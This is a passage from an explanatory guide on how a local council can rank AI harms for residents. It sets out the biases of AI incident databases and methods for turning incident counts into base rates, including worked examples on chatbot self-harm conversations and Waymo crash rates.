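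The evidence that developers give too little attention to malicious use is much stronger than the evidence that researchers do, since the researchers' 17% is not far below the 22% in the incident records. Those records are also an imperfect standard for judging either group, because journalists may miss harms that build up slowly, such as worsening job quality. Rao and colleagues regard researchers' greater attention to these harms as foresight. The developers' percentages count a copied passage every time it appears, so they partly measure how often developers reuse the same wording.

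The comparison still helps the council decide whom to ask. If it consulted only the engineers who built its assistant, they would probably give a good account of how the assistant could produce wrong or biased answers, but say little about fraud or jobs. Academic researchers might add lost jobs and overreliance. The council would do better to ask the staff who deal with fraud about fake council assistants.

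### Writing the final list

After gathering the harms and merging duplicates, the organiser should make the lines about equally broad. A practical rule is to limit each line to one kind of event with one main kind of damage. "Shows a resident's record to a stranger" and "gives a tenant wrong benefit advice" are similar in breadth, but "privacy" is broader than "gives wrong advice about the housing benefit deadline". If a broad line needs explaining, it is better to list examples under it than to make each one a separate line. Every line should then have the same number of examples, because naming a category's parts can itself raise its support.

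People may pay more attention to the harms they read first. Giving each participant the list in a different random order will spread this extra attention evenly across the harms, but won't eliminate it.

The list should also have an open "other" line. As the fault-tree experiments showed, that line won't make up for missing harms if people only score it. The organiser should ask participants to name what is missing and whom it would affect, then add their answers as full lines before anyone ranks the list.

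The last choice is whether people rank every harm or select a few. The council's eight harms are easy enough to rank in full. Ranking 24 harms means ordering 276 pairs, and many participants will have no real opinion about the middle of the list. Selecting five is quicker, but it favours vivid harms and can't distinguish a harm that everyone would put sixth from one that everyone would put last. With a long list, the organiser can ask people to select first and then rank a shortlist. The shortlist should also include harms that few people selected if there is good evidence that they cause frequent or severe damage. Otherwise, the first round will remove the undramatic harms that people already overlook because of availability bias.

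## What AI incident records contain and what they miss

Once the council has its list of harms, it needs evidence of how often each one happens. It can look in public databases of AI incidents, which hold thousands of cases. Most of these cases come from news stories, so the databases have many of the same gaps as the residents' memories.

### The main sources

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on submitted reports, usually news articles. Anyone can submit one through a web form, and an editor decides whether it belongs. The AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors group reports of the same event under one entry. In March 2025, entries had between 1 and 58 reports each (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

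The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. It belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which explains the process in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
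2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm, and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately. If most of the articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model writes a summary from three articles in different outlets, favouring highly ranked ones. It compares the event with the ten most similar entries and either merges it with one of them or creates a new entry.

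The OECD puts the result at about 10 new entries a day in one part of its description and about 30 in another.

The third source, MIT's incident tracker, uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and label each incident by type and by severity across ten categories of harm. This makes the AIID much easier to sort. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it warns that the underlying reports are a biased sample and calls any trends indicative. If a harm looks common in both the tracker and the AIID, the council has learned nothing extra, because the tracker adds no incidents of its own.

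### Why the totals differ

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the AIID had 1,460 incidents, while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and examines why the totals differ so much. AIM's total is larger partly because it includes hazards as well as incidents, although the AIID counts near misses as incidents, which should raise its own total. AIM also searches world news automatically, so it finds events that no volunteer would submit to the AIID.

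AIM's total also includes many duplicates. AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days after an event, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. News about AI harm often arrives much later, as victims sue and regulators investigate. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared the date a harm began with the date a database gave it, for incidents where they knew both. The median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were at least 485 days.

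Some entries cover many events. One AIM entry, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), summarises an article about a year of fake videos and voices, whose volume had grown by nearly 900%. Mengesha and colleagues call such stories composite narratives. In a raw count, this entry has the same weight as an entry about a single car crash.

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM and the AIID for US cases of chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. AIM had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed composite narratives and duplicates. The AIID had 12 matching entries, six of which described individual cases. AIM had fewer separate cases despite having far more entries, though the two searches were not identical.

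The other six AIID entries were three safety tests and three composite narratives. A language model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost entirely because of two of the composite narratives. An organiser could therefore report six, 12 or 100,000 cases from the same search.

Editors of AI incident databases have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to cause harm, and it is hard to say when the harm ended because some families lost their children to foster care. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the whole scandal,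 while crashes involving the same model of self-driving car often have separate entries.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged the AIID, AIM and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, and tried to remove the overlap. They dropped AIM entries in which AI had caused no actual harm and treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Their language models kept uncertain matches separate, so some duplicates probably remain.

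### Six filters between a harm and a record

Duplicates inflate counts, but missing cases are a much bigger problem. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to appear in a database. A harm's inclusion probability is its chance of passing all six.

The table shows how likely two harms from the council's list are to pass each filter. The probabilities are invented, and each applies only to harms that have passed the filters above it.

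| Filter | What has to happen | Leaked medical record | Wrong benefit advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI was involved | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
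| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 1 | 1 |
| **Inclusion probability** | **All six** | **0.18** | **0.0005** |

When an AI system sends a medical record to a stranger, the stranger knows at once that something has gone wrong, and a journalist will probably want the story. A tenant who gets the wrong housing benefit deadline from a council's chatbot may never find out that it was wrong. If she does, she may think she misread the rules, and the council may already have deleted the conversation. Even if she has a copy, a newspaper is unlikely to report a month's lost benefit.

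Suppose councils across the country cause 100 leaks and 20,000 cases of wrong advice in a year. On average, the database would gain 18 leaks and 10 cases of wrong advice, making leaks look nearly twice as common as wrong advice when wrong advice is actually 200 times as common. This can happen even if no single filter strongly favours leaks, because the filters' effects multiply.

Mengesha and colleagues give similar examples. A chatbot in the United States that produces a shocking reply is likely to be recorded, especially if the reply goes viral and the company apologises. A credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be. The damage is spread over many people, none of them can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the system before anyone notices the pattern. The chance of being recorded is somewhere between these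 two for algorithmic bias cases that reach court.

Their study of chatbots and self-harm also roughly shows how much the filters can remove. They used figures from OpenAI and estimates of how many people use chatbots to calculate that chatbots gave a harmful or inadequate response in about 4 million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. The calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The AIID had only 12 matching entries. Most of the conversations presumably led to no visible injury, and nobody but the user saw them.

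### Who and what gets recorded

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the top seven names on the AIID's list of submitters accounted for more than 70% of its 657 incidents in May 2024. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which could be any number of people. Another was Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, who had submitted 149 incidents, or 23%. The news outlets that appeared most often were the *Guardian*, the *Verge* and the *New York Times*.

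Richards and colleagues found the same pattern in March 2025, when a few people had submitted hundreds of reports each and most had submitted one. The most active were current or former editors. The database had seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system police use to locate gunfire, and Richards and colleagues noted that the interests of a small team of editors might explain that focus. One frequent submitter said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when nothing new turned up or they ran out of time. The number of reports attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure even of how much attention it received.

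Large American companies also appear often. Richards and colleagues found that 35% of the AIID's incidents involved a system developed or deployed by one of 16 big technology companies. These companies have billions of users and may well cause a large share of the harm, so their share of incidents is not necessarily a sign of bias. Allmendinger and colleagues, however, believe the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In their own data, five companies accounted for 76% of 1,901 incidents, but they included only incidents they could match to companies that file reports with the US financial regulator, so the figure is weak evidence about incidents in general.

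The pattern by country is harder to explain by differences in AI use alone. Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository came from the United States and 2% from India. The AIID relies almost exclusively on English-language media, so it is likely to miss harms reported only in Hindi or Portuguese newspapers.

Even English-language newspapers differ in which harms they cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects into the seven domains of the MIT repository. The articles were published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned a risk.

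| Risk | Highest share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | South Africa, 44.6% | Israel, 25.1% |
| Malicious use | Australia, 38.6% | United States, 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | Israel, 25.9% | India, 15.5% |
| Misinformation | Australia, 21.9% | Israel, 15.4% |

In the United States, coverage also varied with the outlet's political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36% of their articles, compared with 25% for left-leaning outlets, and malicious use in 43%, compared with 36%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm less often, in 26% of articles compared with 37%.

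The same label could also refer to very different complaints. Discrimination stories in right-leaning outlets were about chatbots biased against conservatives, while those in left-leaning outlets were about mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour. If an organiser shows people a total for "discrimination", each person may imagine the cases their usual newspaper covers.

Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls, so their percentages describe free news. They studied news coverage, not incident databases, but a database built from news would almost certainly have similar differences. The real rates of harm may also differ between countries, and the study can't separate that effect from editors' choices.

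Coverage also changes over time. The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted AIM's entries into 14 themes, including privacy, health, child safety and cyberattacks. Some themes grew as a share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. A theme's share can fall while the number of reports about it rises, if other themes grow faster. A council that looked only at the latest year might drop a harm because journalists had moved on.

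*Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) traced a shift in the AIID from robot accidents, through self-driving cars and biased algorithms, to chatbots and fake images after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. It also found that the database took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a data collection problem, not because there were fewer incidents.

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents involving malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022. If the dip made the 2022 count artificially low, some of that growth may not be real. Part of any increase also comes from growth in news about AI. The OECD found that AIM's incidents were increasing in number but not as a share of AI news. Its website describes that share as falling, and a talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, describes it as stable.

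### When raw counts become base rates

Suppose the council wants to correct for the effect of news coverage of the leak. A facilitator searches a database and shows the residents the counts from the earlier example: 18 leaks and 10 cases of wrong benefit advice. The ten residents who put leaks first will think the evidence supports them. Another resident, who works at an advice centre and sees tenants with wrong information every week, may decide her experience is unusual and move benefit advice down. This would make her ranking worse, because her experience is better evidence than the counts.

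The facilitator gave the residents data drawn from the same coverage that had made leaks salient. Lichtenstein and colleagues would have done the same if they had counted the deaths reported in the local newspaper, where homicides far outnumbered suicides, and given participants the totals as base rates.

A number from a database may also sway people more than a headline does. Pachur suggested that people partly discount what they know only from the media. If so, they have less reason to discount a figure when they don't realise that it also came from the media. AIM carries a notice that nobody should report its contents as the official view of the OECD or its members, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. A slide headed "OECD figures" would give residents the impression that the OECD had checked and endorsed them.

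Database entries are also a poor guide to how bad a typical leak is, because surprising and controversial cases are more likely to reach the news.

### The case for using the records

The people who run the AIID know about these limits. Atherton told Booth that reporting captures only a fraction of what people experience, and that more media scrutiny explains part of the rise in incidents. But he considers news one of the best public sources, and argues that nobody can fix failures without tracking them. Paeth and colleagues, who include Atherton, add that people in aviation and cybersecurity record incidents despite missing information. They recommend marking which facts are known and which are only likely, so that later users can decide how much to rely on each.

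One well-documented case from a database is enough to answer a resident who dismisses fake council assistants as science fiction. Entries also record who was harmed, what the system did and how the people responsible reacted, details an organiser needs when writing descriptions of harms.

Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the number of recorded cases is a minimum. If a database holds 18 separate leaks, at least 18 leaks have probably happened, though some AIID entries are only allegations. A minimum can show that a harm is more common than people think, but not which of two harms is more common. In the council's example, the minimums are 18 for the first harm and 10 for the second, but the second is 200 times as common.

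Another argument is that comparing two periods is safer than trusting a single total, because a bias that stays the same will largely cancel out. This works only if the database's methods and the news coverage it draws on stay about the same. The AIID's dip in 2022 is one exception. AIM changed its classification method in November 2024, and the OECD has been reprocessing older entries to make them consistent.

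Refusing to use the records would also have a drawback, because the residents would have only their memories, which draw on some of the same news with no record of where each example came from. An organiser can at least check a database for duplicates, look up its sources and ask what is missing. The next step is to [correct the counts for missing cases and exposure](#), which isn't possible with memories.

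### What mandatory reporting will add

Laws that require companies to report incidents should help with the disclosure filter, because regulators can then learn of serious harms without relying on the news. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" AI systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report them to the EU's AI Office.

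Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the reports go to authorities rather than the public, so people may not hear of the incidents. Mengesha and colleagues add that nobody has a duty to combine or publish the reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower. They apply to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires companies to make the incident reports public. A tenant's loss of a month's benefit because of a council's chatbot would be far below the threshold in both states.

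| Law | Who reports | What they report | Will the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No duty to publish |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No duty to publish |

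Companies rarely supply the missing information. US-listed companies must tell investors about risks that could affect their finances, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that these companies had disclosed only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents in their filings. Richards and colleagues found only five official company responses among the 163 reports that the AIID's editors had tagged as responses.

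Even with reporting duties, harms that nobody noticed and details that nobody recorded or kept will be missing. Paeth and colleagues warn that companies may not have logged what a system did, or may have lost the logs, and that it is often impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI. If authorities start to publish reports, the harms the law covers will start to look more common than those it leaves out. For frequent, minor harms such as wrong benefit advice, the council will learn more by checking a random sample of its own chatbot's conversations.

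## Turning incident counts into usable base rates

To work out a base rate, the council needs to know how many times a harm happened and how many opportunities it had to happen, which is its exposure. Incident databases hold a small, skewed part of the first number and none of the second. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate both from public sources. An organiser can follow it in five steps:

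1. Define the event to count and the population to count it in.
2. Look for a source that measures it directly.
3. If there isn't one, combine partial sources into an estimate.
4. If that fails, ask experts for a plausible range.
5. If the range is too wide or the experts can't agree, give no number.

### Defining the event and the population

Mengesha and colleagues write every question in the same form, which they call SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The council could ask two such questions:

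- Among conversations in which a resident asks about housing benefit, how many contain wrong advice per year?
- Among conversations in which the assistant looks up a resident's record, how many show it to the wrong person per year?

Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations about housing benefit a year and gives wrong advice in 2% of them. It also looks up 40,000 records a year and shows one of them to a stranger. Because the two rates have different denominators, residents should instead compare the yearly totals, which are 200 cases of wrong advice and one leak.

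Rates are still useful because an organiser can apply them elsewhere. A council that hasn't launched its assistant yet has no cases to count, but it can estimate how many to expect by multiplying a neighbouring council's 2% rate by the number of benefit conversations it expects.

A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who die by suicide with a chatbot's help. A database search would find few exact matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or teenagers who survived. If partial matches greatly outnumber exact ones, widening the question may be better.

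### Four tiers of evidence

Mengesha and colleagues sort estimates into four tiers, from the strongest evidence to none.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file with a regulator |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Census data and a survey on scams, to estimate how many people voice-clone fraud reaches |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | A panel's lowest and highest credible figures |
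| 4 | Give no number | The plausible range spans a factor of more than 100 |

The number of cases and the exposure can fall in different tiers. A rate is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two.

The council can often reach the first tier for its own assistant. If staff check 500 randomly chosen benefit conversations and find wrong advice in 10, the error rate in the sample is 2%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%, or about 100 to 360 cases in 10,000 conversations. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on which errors journalists choose to report. The method works less well for leaks, which are so rare that 500 conversations would probably contain none.

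Database counts can still serve as a minimum in the second tier, but they are usually too far below the estimate to affect it.

### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues used this method to produce the earlier figure of about 4 million harmful American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. They also estimated the number for 2024 to see how the problem had changed. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, which makes it look as if the problem grew sixfold.

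Nobody publishes the number of such conversations, so the researchers built a second-tier estimate:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers took 18% of them to be American, then scaled up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
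2. **Exposure.** In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For January 2024, that gives about 51,000 conversations a week. The yearly totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.
3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's test results, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these shares month by month gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

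| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Exposure (all such conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations per exposed conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 times |

So the risk per conversation fell while the number of harmful conversations grew. People ranking harms need the second row, because the priority formula uses the number of cases, while the last row shows whether the new models are an improvement. The database entries greatly exaggerate the growth in cases, and would mislead anyone who used them to judge how dangerous each conversation is.

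The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, applies to every week of both years, to American users and to other companies' chatbots.
- Each of these users has one such conversation a week.
- Web traffic is a fair guide to each company's share of users, and the number of users grew steadily between the published figures.
- Chatbots respond in real conversations as ChatGPT did in OpenAI's tests, and other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace.
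- A response that OpenAI classes as undesired is one that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter. The alternatives below are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Harmful conversations, 2024 | Harmful conversations, 2025 | Rate, 2024 | Rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 million | 4 million | 0.60 | 0.33 |
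| 0.3% of users have such conversations, not 0.15% | 4.8 million | 8 million | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Undesired responses half as common throughout | 1.2 million | 2 million | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| No improvement in responses | 2.4 million | 7.2 million | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| No improvement in other companies' chatbots, which have 35% of the conversations in 2025 | 2.4 million | 5.1 million | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Doubling the 0.15% doubles both the number of cases and the exposure, so the rate, which shows whether chatbots became safer, stays the same. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes entirely from the assumed improvement in responses.

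That improvement is also the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, and warns that error rates on them don't represent average use, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it misses people who mention self-harm less directly. These errors have opposite effects on the estimate, so it is hard to say whether 4 million is too high or too low.

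The evidence that responses improved is stronger than the evidence for how much they improved. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses on self-harm and suicide fell by 65% as it introduced its new safeguards and model. Clinicians who compared models on difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The researchers' figure fell from 60% to 8%, a drop of 87%.

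Mengesha and colleagues tested their conclusion with a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Both factors were rough judgements. The simulation gave a weight of 59% to harm per conversation falling while exposure rose, 10% to both rising, and 32% to no clear answer. It varied harm and exposure independently, but a mistake in the 0.15% figure would move both together, so the simulation overstates how uncertain such a mistake would make the rate.

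### Correcting for cases that never reach a database

When an organiser has only database counts, the simplest correction is to divide by the inclusion probability:

estimated cases = recorded cases ÷ inclusion probability

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a database has 100 cases of chatbots giving offensive replies, which users like to post online, and 20 cases of chatbots giving wrong advice about benefits.

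| Harm | Recorded cases | Inclusion probability | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Wrong benefit advice | 20 | 0.01 | 2,000 |

The correction reverses the order of the two harms. But if the inclusion probability for wrong advice were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the estimate would fall to 200 and the harms would tie. Few people could say with confidence which probability is right. Mengesha and colleagues describe inclusion probabilities only as high, moderate or low, so an organiser who wants a number has to find or guess one. Small counts add more uncertainty. Chance alone could easily have produced 12 or 30 recorded cases instead of 20, which would change the estimate at 0.01 to 1,200 or 3,000.

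The best source for an inclusion probability is a survey that asks victims whether they reported what happened. For fraud, Mengesha and colleagues found surveys from 2005 to 2017 that suggest only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the United States complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated images and voices. Multiplying by about 20 to include victims who didn't complain gives 1.24 million. But the surveys are old, and nobody knows how many of the scams used AI.

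### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing without requiring the inclusion probability in advance. Biologists developed it to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For incidents, two lists take the place of the two catches.

Suppose one database has 60 incidents of a certain kind, another has 90, and 45 are in both. The first database has half of the incidents in the second (45 out of 90). If it has also caught half of all incidents, the total must be twice 60:

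total = 60 × 90 ÷ 45 = 120

The two databases have 105 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that both missed another 15.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this assumption often fails in public health and demography, where a case on one list tends to be on the other too. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimated total too small.

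AI incident databases almost certainly have this problem, because they rely on much of the same news. Suppose 1,200 incidents happened and newspapers reported 120 of them. One database includes half of the reported incidents and the other includes three quarters, independently of each other. The databases then contain about 60 and 90 incidents, with 45 in common, and the formula again gives 120. This is a correct estimate of how many incidents reached the news, but it leaves out the 1,080 that didn't.

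An organiser can test how much this matters by assuming different amounts of dependence. A common measure is the odds ratio: how many times higher the odds of being in the second list are for an incident in the first list than for one outside it. In the example, 15 incidents are only in the first list and 45 only in the second, so:

missing incidents = odds ratio × 15 × 45 ÷ 45 = odds ratio × 15

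| Odds ratio | Missing incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent lists) | 15 | 120 |
| 5 | 75 | 180 |
| 10 | 150 | 255 |
| 73 (the example with 1,200 incidents) | 1,095 | 1,200 |

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) describes a similar test on estimates of deaths in Kosovo. Slight dependence barely changed the totals, and stronger dependence raised them, though they stayed within a factor of ten of the original estimates. According to *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020), people who can agree on limits to the dependence can calculate a range for the total, even if they can't agree on a single value. But for AI incidents, nobody has a good reason to set the limit at 5, 10 or 73.

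It helps to use more lists, from sources that work differently. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate deaths that none of them recorded. The method tracks which systems reported each incident and makes separate estimates for different groups of incidents. It estimates deaths as well as incidents, since one incident can kill many people. For wrong benefit advice, the council could compare its complaints with the cases seen by a local advice centre. These lists might still overlap too much, because residents who know their rights are more likely to appear in both.

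### How far missing cases could change the order

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend a more cautious method, which is to calculate how far unreported incidents could change a result. They use bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which require no assumption about what the missing cases are like and widen as the share of missing cases grows.

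Srivastava and Sah don't work through any numbers, but the same idea applies to the earlier example of a database with 18 leaks and 10 cases of wrong benefit advice. Leaks make up 64% of its cases. At the extremes, the missing cases are either all wrong advice or all leaks.

| Share of all cases that are missing | Lowest possible share of leaks | Highest possible share of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 68% |
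| 50% | 32% | 82% |
| 90% | 6% | 96% |

We can be certain that leaks are the more common harm only if fewer than about 22% of cases are missing, and in that example more than 99% were. Although the bounds don't give the council a better number, they can keep a facilitator from presenting 18 and 10 as evidence about which harm is more common.

### An index of incidents and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to calculate a rate of harm relative to use for AI as a whole, similar to deaths per mile in road safety. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where lead author Trout works, did the analysis and has a commercial interest in showing that insurers can cover AI.

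The analysis compares two indices, each set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four measures: entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, reports from OpenAI, and reports from Anthropic, with the company reports covering matters such as harmful content and banned accounts. The usage index combines users, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%.

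The company recalculated the result, leaving out one or two measures at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose in the version that left out both the database and the lawsuits, partly because of missing data for 2023.

But these tests can't detect a bias that affects the main measures in the same way. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents as AI failures become less newsworthy. If so, the ratio would fall even if AI were no safer. The size of the fall also depends heavily on the choice of measures. Database entries fell by 91% relative to business spending between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's moderation reports fell by only 12.5% relative to ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025, though that was over one year rather than two.

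The index also counts very different things as incidents, including banned accounts, which may be harms the company prevented, and lawsuits, which are allegations. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that three yearly figures are too few for strong conclusions. They also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, a claim an insurer would be unlikely to make if it only wanted the risk to look small.

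A more basic problem for a harm ranking is that the index combines all harms, so it can't help the council decide whether leaks or wrong advice happen more often. It does give an organiser a good reason not to tell participants that rising incident counts alone mean AI is becoming more dangerous.

### A good denominator: Waymo's crash rates

Driverless cars are one of the few AI systems with good data on both harm and exposure. American regulators require operators to report crashes, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver.

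Waymo reports that its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. At that rate, its cars had been in about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles by June 2026, whoever was at fault. A list of those crashes would look alarming to anyone who didn't know that human drivers would have had over 1,000 in the same distance.

The human figure comes from police records in the areas where Waymo operates, with extra weight on the places where its cars drive most. It also includes a correction for unreported crashes. The US road safety regulator estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the inclusion probability is 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

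Waymo is judging its own product, but an outside study reached a similar result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The police-reportable figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare.

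The researchers had to do a lot of work to make the comparison fair because companies had reported even tiny bumps. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, only 22% were serious enough for a person to report. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for the other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that a video of the second incident spread widely on social media. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026, and the company paused freeway rides everywhere. Waymo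 said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

The crash rates are good evidence that driverless taxis don't injure more people than human drivers do, though someone who saw the video might conclude otherwise. But the rates end in June, and the human figures leave out freeways, so an organiser can't tell from them whether Waymo is safe near freeway construction workers. To judge that, the organiser would need to know how often Waymo's cars drove into closed areas per thousand closures they encountered, and the same figure for human drivers. The regulator had seen similar incidents in May, and it had good reason to act before anyone was hurt.

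An organiser should therefore check that a base rate measures the harm on the list. Waymo's figures are what people need when ranking "injures someone in a crash", but would wrongly reassure them about "ignores emergency crews and road closures".

### When to withhold a number

Some harms have no usable rate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often American police arrest the wrong person because of facial recognition. They found two documented cases for 2024. Their best figure for how often police use the technology was about 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years, which leaves out the state and local police who make most such searches. These numbers are four orders of magnitude apart, so the researchers gave no estimate.

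They also gave none for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. Recorded breaches at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably came from changes in who supplied the data. Exposure is especially hard to estimate for deliberate harms, because attackers hide their activity and failed attacks often go unreported. The council would have the same trouble estimating exposure to scammers who pose as its assistant.

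Before showing participants a corrected number, an organiser should calculate a low and a high version of it by varying the assumptions that matter most. Three rules can then decide what to show:

- If the high version is more than 100 times the low one, withhold the estimate. This is the limit that Mengesha and colleagues use for abstaining.
- If the range is narrower, show both ends of it.
- Say that one harm is more common than another only if their ranges don't overlap.

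If the inclusion probability for offensive replies is between 0.33 and 0.67, the 100 recorded cases represent about 150 to 300 actual cases. The table shows how different ranges would affect the estimate for wrong benefit advice.

| Inclusion probability for wrong advice | Estimated cases from 20 recorded | What to show participants |
|---|---|---|
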